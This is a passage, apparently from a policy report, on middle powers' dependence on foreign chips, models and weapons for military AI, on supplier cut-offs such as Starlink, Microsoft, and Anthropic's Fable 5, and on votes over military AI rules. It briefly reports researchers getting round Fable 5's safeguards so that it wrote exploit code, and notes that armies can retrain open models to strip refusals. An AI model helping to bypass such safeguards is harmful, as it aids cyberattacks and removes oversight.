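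Baykar's most ambitious aircraft is the Kızılelma, a jet-powered unmanned fighter. Hürriyet Daily News quotes Baykar's chief executive as saying that all its systems except the engine were developed domestically. The parts are not necessarily all Turkish, since no Turkish factory makes advanced processors. The engine comes from Ivchenko-Progress, a Ukrainian state company. Quwa's *How a New Domestic Turbofan Hopes to Break a Critical Chokepoint* reports that a Turkish replacement should reach Baykar for testing in early 2027, but it has not yet flown in the Kızılelma. Indonesia has agreed to buy 12 Kızılelmas, with deliveries from 2028 and options for up to 48 more.

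Ukraine could therefore delay production of new Kızılelmas, probably within months, depending on how many engines Baykar has in stock. It has little reason to, because it also buys Turkish arms. Russia could cause the same delay by bombing the engine factory. Drones already delivered would keep flying until their engines needed an overhaul.

Güvenç (2026), in *Can Turkey’s defense industry deliver strategic autonomy for Ankara?*, doubts claims that Türkiye has freed itself from foreign suppliers. Türkiye still imports engines for tanks, aircraft and ships and the seekers that guide air-to-air missiles, and it has gone back to buying complete fighters. But its imports come from several countries, including Germany (31 per cent), Spain (29 per cent) and Italy (19 per cent). On the measure applied earlier to India and Pakistan, that is like buying equally from at least four suppliers, so one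 government's refusal to sell would affect particular weapons more than the whole force.

### South Korea: chipmakers with an army short of chips

South Korea looks better placed than almost any other middle power to build sovereign military AI. Its firms make much of the world's high-speed memory, and it has advanced chip factories. It was the ninth-largest arms exporter in 2021–25, with 58 per cent of its sales going to Poland. It also hosted the 2024 REAIM summit on responsible military AI. IISS (2025) describes South Korea's work on global rules for military AI as a way of shaping international conditions for its own AI industry. A government that intends to sell AI weapons has a commercial interest in rules its products can meet. This may make it a more constructive host, though hardly a neutral one.

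South Korea's army has very little computing power. It estimates that it needs about 50,000 graphics processors, more than the roughly 38,000 in the Indian government's shared computing pool. Asia Business Daily's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them* reported in April 2026 that the defence ministry and its research agency had around 500 together. The agency dropped a plan to buy 320 more because it had nowhere to put them. Security rules bar the armed forces from using private clouds, and a hardened underground data centre would cost more than two trillion won, or about 1.4 billion dollars. The ministry nonetheless plans to cut the number of guards at its front-line outposts from 22,000 to about 6,000 and rely on AI surveillance.

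Korean companies are offering to fill the gap with domestic models. Naver, the country's main search company, wants to combine its HyperCLOVA X model with small data centres at bases, on ships and in mobile command posts, so the software keeps running if the network fails (Lee, 2026, *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector*). If the army owned the machines, this might also get round the ban on private clouds. In May 2026 SK Telecom agreed with the defence ministry to adapt a government-backed foundation model for military use (W.Media, 2026, *South Korea’s Defense Ministry signs MoU with SK Telecom to use AI*).

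South Korea relies on American technology for some of its weapons. Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI) signed up to use Hivemind Enterprise, autonomy software from the American firm Shield AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *KAI Validates Autonomous Flight with US Unmanned Combat Aircraft*. KAI's new KF-21 fighter uses American-designed F414 engines that a Korean firm builds under licence. KAI also leads a five-year project to develop Korean AI chips for drones and satellites, according to OECD's *South Korea Develops Domestic AI Semiconductors for Autonomous Military Drones* (2026). The project's budget of 95.3 billion won, about 65 million dollars, is small for chip design.

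The South Korean government has been reluctant to buy domestic unmanned systems. Financial News (2026) reports that Hanwha Aerospace's robotic vehicle, the Arion-SMET, won an army competition in July 2026, but the proposed 2027 budget gave the project 350 million of the 8.8 billion won requested. The same budget included 95 per cent of the money requested for foreign medium-range attack drones (Financial News, 2026).

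The United States could disrupt all this more than any other country, since it supplies 93 per cent of South Korea's imported major arms. Losing Hivemind would slow the development of new drones, and fighters would be grounded over months if engine parts stopped arriving. A Korean language model on a Korean army server with American processors would keep working until the hardware wore out.

### Ukraine: the pilot picks the target, the drone flies the last stretch

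Russian jamming gave Ukraine an urgent reason to put AI on small drones. A first-person-view (FPV) drone carries a camera and explosives, and its pilot steers it by video until it hits. Jamming is worst near the target, so many drones lose their signal in the last few hundred metres.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module called TFL-1 for this problem. According to DroneXL (2026), the pilot marks a target from up to 1,000 metres away, and an onboard computer then tracks it on camera and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails completely. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers that distance in 36 seconds. Because a person selects the target, this is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definitions. But if the signal is lost, nobody can call off the attack, even if the pilot realises that the target is an ambulance.

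The TFL-1 guidance module is cheap. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) put the price of a complete drone with the module at 18,500 hryvnias, less than 500 dollars. The Fourth Law's founder predicted then that most front-line drones would have similar guidance within six to nine months, but deliveries appear to be slower. In July 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Skyfall and Auterion, a Swiss-American software company, began delivering 50,000 drones with another guidance system, Skynode S, according to Janes. Ukraine planned to buy millions of drones for 2026, so even this order covers a few per cent of them at most.

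Ukraine's more distinctive asset is its data. The defence ministry's Avengers platform holds about five million battlefield images and video frames, many of them from DELTA, the army's digital map of the war. Software trained on them analyses more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and helps identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, according to ministry figures quoted in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). The ministry gives no rate of false alarms, which matters at least as much because the software could mistake civilian vehicles for targets.

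Ukraine now trades access to this material. It announced a data partnership with Germany in April 2026 and signed one with Britain in August. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to twelve British defence firms may train models on the images, but that the data stay inside the Ukrainian system. Ukraine can therefore end a partner's access, but presumably can't recall a model the partner has already trained. Some footage is also reaching foreign developers by other routes. Hale (2026) describes in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* a plan by the American company Enabled Intelligence to train drone models on 500,000 hours of video.

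The data lose value quickly. The UK government estimates that Ukrainian drone technology evolves every six weeks on average. If a guidance model lost a fifth of its remaining hit rate every six weeks without retraining, a rate invented for illustration, it would have about 38 per cent of its original hit rate after half a year and 14 per cent after a year. Decay of this kind explains why an army at war needs control of its data and software more than a large stock of drones. No peacetime army gets new examples as fast as Ukraine does, so partners that want a current model have to keep returning to Ukraine for data.

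Ukraine's weak point is its reliance on cheap Chinese drone parts. China has restricted exports of drones and their parts to Ukraine and Russia since September 2024, according to CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power*, and RUSI (2025) adds that it limits or closely checks Ukraine's access to the permanent magnets in drone motors. In October 2025 the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian think tank, still found an overwhelming reliance on Chinese parts (FDD's *China is a Key Factor in Ukraine’s Surging Drone Industry* (2025)). RBC-Ukraine cites estimates that the Chinese share had fallen to about 38 per cent in some drones by June 2026. Ukraine can build drones with no parts imported from China, but not yet in large numbers, because Chinese parts are much cheaper (DroneXL (2026), relaying the New York Times).

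China could therefore cut Ukraine's drone production within weeks or months, as stocks of motors and magnets ran down, without restricting its access to AI. American suppliers are important for other functions. Palantir, an American data company, helped to build the "Dataroom", a secure system in which Ukrainian firms train and test their algorithms (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). Losing the Dataroom would slow development, but the drones at the front would keep their software.

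An American ban could not easily keep small processors out of weapons either. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reported that Ukrainian intelligence had found an NVIDIA Jetson, a computer small enough to fit in a drone, inside a new Russian cruise missile. If Russia can obtain such parts under sanctions, a friendly middle power should have little trouble.

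### France, Germany and the United Kingdom

Large American AI firms are pursuing contracts with allied defence ministries and present their work as support for American and NATO aims. In the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) expects this to push other governments towards their own suppliers and warns that they may end up with incompatible national systems. France, Germany and Britain have responded quite differently.

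France has gone furthest in buying AI from its own companies. In December 2025 the armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral that gives the services access to its models on infrastructure under French control. Mistral's best models trail the best American ones, but they may be good enough for work such as summarising reports. The hardware is partly American. Orange, the national telecoms company, and the American firm HPE built the ministry's classified AI supercomputer near Paris with NVIDIA processors. France's domestic intelligence service also renewed its contract with the American firm Palantir in December 2025.

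No foreign government could switch off a Mistral model on a French military server. The United States could refuse to sell France the next generation of processors, but the effect would build over several years as France's existing machines aged. France is also not among the 40 largest arms importers, and it is the second-largest exporter after the United States, with 9.8 per cent of world arms exports.

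Germany's best-known defence AI company is Helsing, founded in Munich in 2021. It makes the HX-2, an attack drone that can stay on target under jamming, and in 2025 announced 6,000 of them for Ukraine. In February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved first orders of attack drones for Germany's own forces from Helsing and a younger firm, Stark. Germany is also paying for the 50,000 Skynode drones for Ukraine, and workers in Germany install the guidance systems. Janes reports that a German-Ukrainian venture in Germany expected to produce at least 10,000 other drones for Ukraine in 2026.

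Germany depends on foreign suppliers for more of its infrastructure than France does. In 2025 the armed forces' IT company chose Google to supply a cloud that runs on German premises with no internet connection. Google could not turn such a system off remotely, but it could stop supplying updates, and security holes would then accumulate over months. Israel supplied 55 per cent of Germany's major arms imports in 2021–25, and the United States supplied 37 per cent.

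Britain relies on American suppliers in almost every layer of its military AI. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir worth up to £750 million over five years and a £400 million contract with Google for a secure cloud. In December it gave Palantir a further £240 million contract without a competition. The United States also supplies 85 per cent of Britain's imported major arms. The software runs on British premises, so an American order to stop supporting it would probably not shut it down at once. But British staff would have to maintain code they did not write, and replacing it would take years.

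The partnership with Ukraine gives Britain a supplier that isn't American. The UK government calls it "AI sovereignty in practice", and the two countries will explore designing low-power chips for drones. British officials are considering using Ukrainian data for decision support and target identification, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*. The first product in line for use is a more modest system that turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors to protect a British base from intruders, including protesters. The joint declaration (UK government (2026)) creates no legal obligations, so either side could leave at any time. Depending on Ukraine may still be better for Britain than depending on the United States, since Ukraine needs British weapons and money at least as much as Britain needs Ukrainian data.

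### The Gulf: American chips on Gulf soil

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and cheap energy but few engineers, so they are buying more computing power than any other middle power outside Europe. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and NVIDIA announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. That November the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to buy up to 35,000 each of NVIDIA's most advanced processors or their equivalent. Each allowance is about one per cent of what Leicht thought a frontier coalition would need.

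These centres are mainly commercial, and American firms will use much of their capacity. The Emirates also has its own open-weight language models, the Falcon series, which its armed forces could run on a modest number of chips.

EDGE, an Emirati state arms group, handles the military side. In November 2025 EDGE and the American company Anduril announced a joint venture to make Omen, an autonomous drone, and the Emirates ordered 50. *SAHA 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that in May 2026 EDGE agreed with Baykar to fit its Al Tariq guided bomb to the Akıncı drone, and that the two companies will offer each other's products to their customers. A country could then buy an armed drone with a Turkish airframe and an Emirati bomb without buying it from the United States or China.

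The Gulf's AI is the easiest to interrupt. An American company could close an account on a hosted model within hours, and would have to if the US government ordered it. If the government refused new chip licences, it would take a few years to have much effect. The data centres are also within range of Iran, whose drones damaged Amazon facilities in the Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Armies that need AI in a war therefore have good reason to keep a smaller model on a computer they can move.

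### How independent the programmes are

The table below compares these states with India, Pakistan and Israel. The weapons column gives the largest foreign supplier's share of each state's major arms imports in 2021–25, and the last column gives the state's share of world exports. Both columns use figures from George and colleagues, which leave out most small drones.

| State | Chips | Models or cloud | Weapons | Exports? |
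|---|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | American designs | Own drone software; little public information on large models | Germany, 31% | Yes, 1.8% |
| South Korea | American designs; own memory | Own language models; American autonomy software | United States, 93% | Yes, 3.0% |
| Ukraine | American designs; Chinese drone parts | Own targeting models; Palantir for some training | United States, 41% | Yes, 0.3% |
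| France | American designs | Own models (Mistral); some Palantir | Few imports | Yes, 9.8% |
| Germany | American designs | Own drone software; Google cloud on German premises | Israel, 55% | Yes, 5.7% |
| United Kingdom | American designs | Palantir and Google | United States, 85% | Yes, 3.4% |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | American designs | American cloud and models; the UAE's own Falcon models | United States, 42% and 77% | UAE yes, on a small scale |
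| India | American designs | Some Western cloud; army cloud on Indian premises | Russia, 40% | Yes, on a small scale |
| Pakistan | Little public information | Little public information; some Chinese research links | China, 80% | Yes, on a small scale |
| Israel | American designs | Own targeting software; American clouds | United States, 68% | Yes, 4.4% |

None of these programmes is sovereign in every layer. American designs dominate the chip column, while five different countries appear as the largest supplier in the weapons column. Concentrated weapons imports are a weaker sign of dependence than they might seem. Britain's imports are more concentrated than Pakistan's, but Britain makes many more of its own weapons, and depending on an old ally is much safer than depending on a government that might change sides.

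How quickly a cut-off takes effect varies more than the degree of dependence. A supplier can end access to a hosted model in hours. In heavy fighting, losing the supply of motors or missiles slows an army within weeks or months, and losing updates can slow it about as fast if the enemy keeps adapting. A ban on chips takes years to have much effect. The supplier that almost all these states share has the most control over chips, so a cut-off by that supplier would take effect slowly unless they run their AI in its cloud.

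The number of independent decision-makers therefore depends on the technology. Most of these states control their targeting software or could replace it with a small model of their own, so a rule on how armies use drones or check target lists needs the consent of nearly all of them. In frontier AI, however, they are customers, and the American government can make many of the decisions for them.

They also supply one another, which makes it harder to restrain them through their suppliers. Seven of the ten rows include one of the world's 25 largest arms exporters. Ukrainian engines power Turkish drones that Indonesia has ordered, Pakistan helped to develop one of Baykar's newest weapons, and India buys radar-hunting munitions from Israel. If one exporter refuses to sell an autonomous weapon without limits on its use, the customer can probably buy from another, so conditions on sales will work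 best where exporters agree on them.

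## What happens when a supplier cuts off access

Exporters rarely agree on conditions, so a supplier that wants to restrain a foreign army usually has to act alone. In one of four cases between 2022 and 2026, a company's refusal stopped a naval attack. In the other three, the customer replaced the service within hours or days, or got it back in under three weeks. So far, dependence on foreign suppliers has done more to make governments want their own AI than to change how any army fights. But most of the national AI projects cited as evidence of this began before the best-known cut-off.

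### Starlink near Crimea, 2022

Ukraine's armed forces have relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, since the Russian invasion. In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones, small uncrewed boats full of explosives, towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, but they lost their connection on the way and washed ashore. Starlink antennas on such boats let operators steer them and watch video to classify targets, according to an analyst quoted in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025).

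Musk refused a Ukrainian request for Starlink coverage near Crimea during an attack, according to both his own account and a Washington Post correction. The two accounts differ on whether Starlink had ever been active there. Musk said it had not, and that he had refused to activate it as far as Sevastopol. The Post's correction, which The Daily Wire reprinted, said he had disabled coverage near the coast before the attack began. The best-known account, from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, is that Musk secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. That account is wrong. Isaacson accepted that he had made a mistake, and Snopes (2023) notes that CNN and the Post corrected their reports.

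Musk said he refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). No government is known to have ordered the refusal. Gupta (2026) points out in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that Musk's authority came only from controlling the network, and that Ukraine had no standing to compel him. People who fear escalation may think he chose well, but one businessman made the decision, and Ukraine could not appeal against it.

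According to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*, three people told Reuters that in a separate episode that month, Musk had ordered an engineer to cut coverage near Beryslav, in the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian offensive. Panicked Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon but got few explanations, according to the Reuters text in The Daily Asian Age (2025). This was more abrupt than Musk's refusal to extend service near Crimea, because soldiers at Beryslav lost a service they were already using.

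Ukraine kept using Starlink because nothing else could replace it at that scale. Ukrainian sea drones attacked Sevastopol harbour in late October 2022, so the refusal of Starlink access delayed such attacks by weeks.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, the IDF's signals-intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. On 25 September Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" specific storage and AI services. He cited Microsoft's standard terms of service, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

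Microsoft acted 50 days after the August article, and by then the recordings were probably gone. Unit 8200 appears to have moved them out of a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Human Rights Watch (2025) called Microsoft's decision an important first step. EFF, a digital rights group, asked Google and Amazon what they were doing about similar concerns and got no substantive answer from either.

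Smith said that Microsoft had not looked at the unit's content, out of respect for customer privacy, and had relied on its own financial records and internal messages. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Microsoft therefore depended on journalists with sources inside Israeli intelligence to enforce a safety term.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026

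In the next dispute, the customer cut off the supplier. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

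When the talks failed around the end of February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security and restricted the use of Claude in the military and in contractors' Pentagon work. Gupta writes that OpenAI stepped in within hours. By early May, the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put frontier AI on its classified networks.

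The courts have split over the government's authority because the Pentagon relied on two separate legal designations. In August, a federal judge in California found one of them to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

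A middle power could not have done what the Pentagon did, because it has no legal hold over an American developer and fewer companies would rush to replace the one it lost. Suppliers therefore have more power to impose terms on India or Britain than on the United States, but they may stop wanting to. On 5 June 2026, a national security directive told American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A company that drops its limits on autonomous weapons to keep its US government contracts would find it awkward to insist on them with India.

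### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to selected organisations that were securing software. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

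The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department often sends such letters about chip sales to China, but had never sent one so broad. The legal basis is uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

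The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners something they could get elsewhere.

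The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, according to DW. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. It promised officials early access to new models and their safeguards. The directive therefore changed the behaviour of an American developer.

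Users had alternatives in the meantime. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that the short-term harm to Europe was small because OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 stayed available. Companies also rushed to sign backup contracts with non-American suppliers of open-weight models, according to a security executive quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Defensive cybersecurity had fewer substitutes. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, and lost that access within days of Anthropic's offer.

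### How other governments reacted

European politicians mostly talked about dependence. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's executive vice president for technology sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call". Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. President Macron proposed a joint French and Indian AI effort. France, which had renewed a contract with Palantir about six months earlier, also announced that it would replace the company with a domestic supplier.

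Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be doing so if it accepted the situation and failed to diversify. In Britain, Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting.

In India, the cut-off revived an argument among technologists. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, wants India to lead the world in applying AI. Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam, an Indian company that trains its own models, has warned of "technological colonisation". According to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026), the American order lent weight to Raghavan's view.

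Few of these people discussed whether Fable 5 was dangerous. One who did, the Finnish MEP Aura Salla, said Europe was better off without models that had such weak safeguards. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that the main international concern was the American "kill switch", although it expects shared safety interests to become more important again if powerful models start causing serious harm across borders. This matters for coordination because Washington presented the order as a security measure, while other governments saw it as evidence of how Washington behaves. Chatham House adds that such restrictions shut out foreign AI safety institutes, whose evidence any joint response to a crisis would need.

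### Sovereign AI projects before and after June

Kerry (2026) wrote in a Brookings commentary on 1 July, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, that about 46 countries were funding about 135 sovereign AI projects. Almost none of these projects were a response to the June cut-off.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, keeps the most detailed count. Its index listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions in January 2026, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter article by one of the index's authors. By the middle of the year the total was 184 projects in 67 countries, with 41 new ones since January. If those 41 came at a steady pace, about four date from after 12 June, and about 98 per cent of the total came earlier. Governments had announced more projects, 51, in the second half of 2025.

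Governments already feared a cut-off before Washington had withdrawn any models, and fear of American power was pushing them towards their own systems. CNAS (2026) warned in February that many countries were hedging against the possibility that Washington would restrict access or use dependence as leverage. Chatham House traces part of the demand for domestic data centres and open models to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that can compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

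The number of sovereign AI projects is also a poor measure of military independence. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets a minimum of only $250,000 in public money for model projects. Most projects are civilian, although the index includes a French defence AI programme and Ukraine's defence data platform. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that about three-fifths of projects have a declared foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so roughly half of all projects have an American partner. NVIDIA supplies the processors for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

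But this dependence may be shrinking. The share of projects with no declared foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent in the first months of 2026. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that more countries are training models from scratch because they worry about losing foreign suppliers. Models trained from scratch now make up about 40 per cent of all model projects, though none is near the frontier.

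### What a supplier can enforce abroad

Suppliers and their governments have four main tools for holding a foreign customer to safety terms.

| Tool | What it can stop | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Use policy | Uses that the supplier finds out about or that the model refuses | Anything on machines or in accounts that the supplier can't see into |
| Cloud shut-off | Hosted models and storage, within hours | Data and software that the customer has already copied elsewhere |
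| Withheld update | Repairs, adaptation to new threats, and new weapons | The version already installed |
| Export licence | New sales and, if the June directive is lawful, remote access | Goods already delivered, and suppliers in other countries |

A use policy works better when the developer builds it into the model. Fable 5's filters check each request, whoever the user is, and pass the ones they block to a weaker model. This works well against cyberattacks, because dangerous code is often recognizable. It works much less well against targeting, because a request to translate an intercepted phone call looks the same whether it comes from a court interpreter or from an officer compiling a list of people to bomb. Large customers can also bargain over the policy. Gupta cites reports that Anthropic's guidelines for classified military use will differ from those for its ordinary products.

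The usual comparison for withheld updates is the F-35, the American stealth fighter that many allies fly. In 2025 the Pentagon denied rumours in Europe that it could switch the aircraft off remotely. But allies depend on the United States for software and for the data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. Without new files, an F-35 would still fly and fight but gradually get worse at spotting threats. This would hurt a country in a long war but matter little in a four-day conflict like the one between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Small drones would lose effectiveness faster, since Ukraine's experience suggests that their software becomes outdated within weeks.

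Refusing to share source code gives a supplier another kind of control. According to Gupta, France has not given India the code for the Rafale's radar, mission computer and electronic warfare system, so India needs French permission to fit its own weapons. France can therefore limit how India modifies the aircraft, but it has no say over which targets India attacks.

Excluding a country from a weapons programme may not make its government change its policy. The United States removed Türkiye from the F-35 programme in 2019 because Türkiye had bought Russian S-400 air defences. Six years later, Türkiye still had the S-400s and was developing two fighters of its own, one of them unmanned.

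All four tools work best against a customer with no alternative source. They are much more reliable at stopping deliveries and services than at controlling the customer's conduct, which the supplier can rarely see.

### What open-weight models put out of reach

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has little control over users beyond the licence, which it can't easily enforce against an army. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese military described a military chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

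Many national projects are built on open-weight models. CNAS found that 14 of the 25 projects that disclose which model they adapted used Llama. A few months after announcing Stargate UAE with American partners, the Emirates released a reasoning model based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Governments are also adding to the supply. Consensus Drift reports that 43 of 50 national language-model projects have released their weights or plan to.

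A country that moves from a hosted model to an open-weight one loses the developer's filters and monitoring, and its engineers can retrain the model to remove refusals. For safety, the worst result of a cut-off would be an army replacing a supervised model with a slightly weaker one that outsiders cannot observe.

A military with a model's open weights still needs hardware to run it. Kimi K3, one of the largest models, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, just loading a model that size would take 2,800 gigabytes, the memory of about 20 NVIDIA H200 processors. That much computing power is above the limit at which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. A model with 70 billion parameters fits on one H200, and about two-thirds of the national models trained from scratch are smaller than that. An army can hide the hardware for the smaller model in a truck, but the larger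 one would need a data centre, which inspectors or spies are more likely to find.

The supply of strong open models may also shrink. After safety tests, Meta decided that its Muse Spark model was unsuitable for open release, and Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach. If others follow, suppliers will have more leverage, and more governments will have a reason to train their own models.

### Whether using the lever weakens it

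Cut-offs have restrained states before. Israel, which had no substitute for American arms, accepted tighter export controls after Washington suspended joint projects over Israeli work on Chinese Harpy drones. The counter-argument is that each cut-off prompts other customers to prepare for the next one, which reduces the supplier's future power over all of them.

A rough calculation shows that the disagreement depends on how likely a cut-off is to drive the customer away for good. Suppose the ability to restrain a customer is worth V a year to the supplier's government, and a cut-off ends that ability permanently, from next year, with probability q. If each year again counts for three-quarters of the one before, the lost years add up to 3V, and the expected loss is 3qV. If q is one in ten, the government expects to lose about a third of a year's influence, which stopping a serious abuse would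 easily justify. If q is one half, it expects to lose a year and a half of influence.

Customers are much more likely to leave at some layers than at others. Users replaced Fable 5 in an afternoon, and Unit 8200 moved its archive in days, but replacing a fighter jet takes decades. So the tools that work fastest are usually the easiest to escape, and a government that cares about long-term influence should be most reluctant to use them. It could also keep more customers by publishing its conditions in advance and applying them to everyone. CNAS recommends that Washington make access more predictable and transparent. The June order came without warning or a published reason, so other governments could not know how to avoid the next one.

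Better evidence would show what customers do after a cut-off. If Unit 8200's recordings ended up on Amazon's servers, Microsoft's decision moved the surveillance without stopping it. A customer changing its conduct to get a service back would be strong evidence that cut-offs lead to restraint, but none of the four cases includes an example of this.

Before June, there were 40 to 50 new sovereign AI projects every six months, which gives a baseline for judging the cut-off's effect on other states. If the numbers for late 2026 and 2027 are much higher, and more of the projects run on Chinese or home-made models, the cut-off probably pushed states away from American suppliers. Even then, defence contracts would be better evidence than announcements. Angela Merkel called for a European internet after Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance of internet traffic in 2013, but in 2025 the German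 armed forces' IT company chose Google to supply its cloud.

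## How middle powers vote on rules for military AI

Foreign governments had no say in the American order that switched off Fable 5, but they can sign declarations, vote at the UN and object in Geneva. Eleven middle powers have the most at stake: India, Pakistan, Israel, Türkiye, South Korea, Ukraine, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Most of them support non-binding rules on military AI. In December 2025, Israel was the only one of the eleven to vote against the UN's resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI. When states discussed binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026, diplomats said four of the eleven resisted. Russia and the United States also opposed binding rules, and either could have blocked them alone.

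### Fewer signatures at REAIM

More than 50 governments endorsed the text of the first REAIM summit in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the second in 2024, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments attending signed on the day, Dawn reported. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had 45 signatories by July, more than a quarter fewer than in 2024.

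China and the United States both endorsed the 2023 text, but only the United States endorsed the 2024 text, and neither endorsed the 2026 text.

Pakistan, Türkiye, South Korea, Ukraine, France, Germany and the United Kingdom are on the 2026 list. India, Israel, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia are not. Japan, which is outside this group of eleven, also signed. Seven of the eleven signed, compared with fewer than a quarter of all UN members. States without military AI have less reason to come to such a summit, so the comparison overstates the eleven's relative support. Still, it is hard to blame the fall in support on countries that are building these systems.

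The text was mild. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". According to RSIS, the text includes only two of the five core recommendations made by an expert commission attached to REAIM. The governments left out the other three, which were a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts to help countries with less capacity.

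Afina told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS adds that relations between the United States and Europe had soured over Greenland, Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. It rejects the idea that a parallel UN process drew support away from REAIM, because the Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI. But that shows only what those two countries intended. Afina found that many states prefer the UN as a forum, and a government that has already voted for a UN text may see little point in signing another.

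### The General Assembly votes of December 2025

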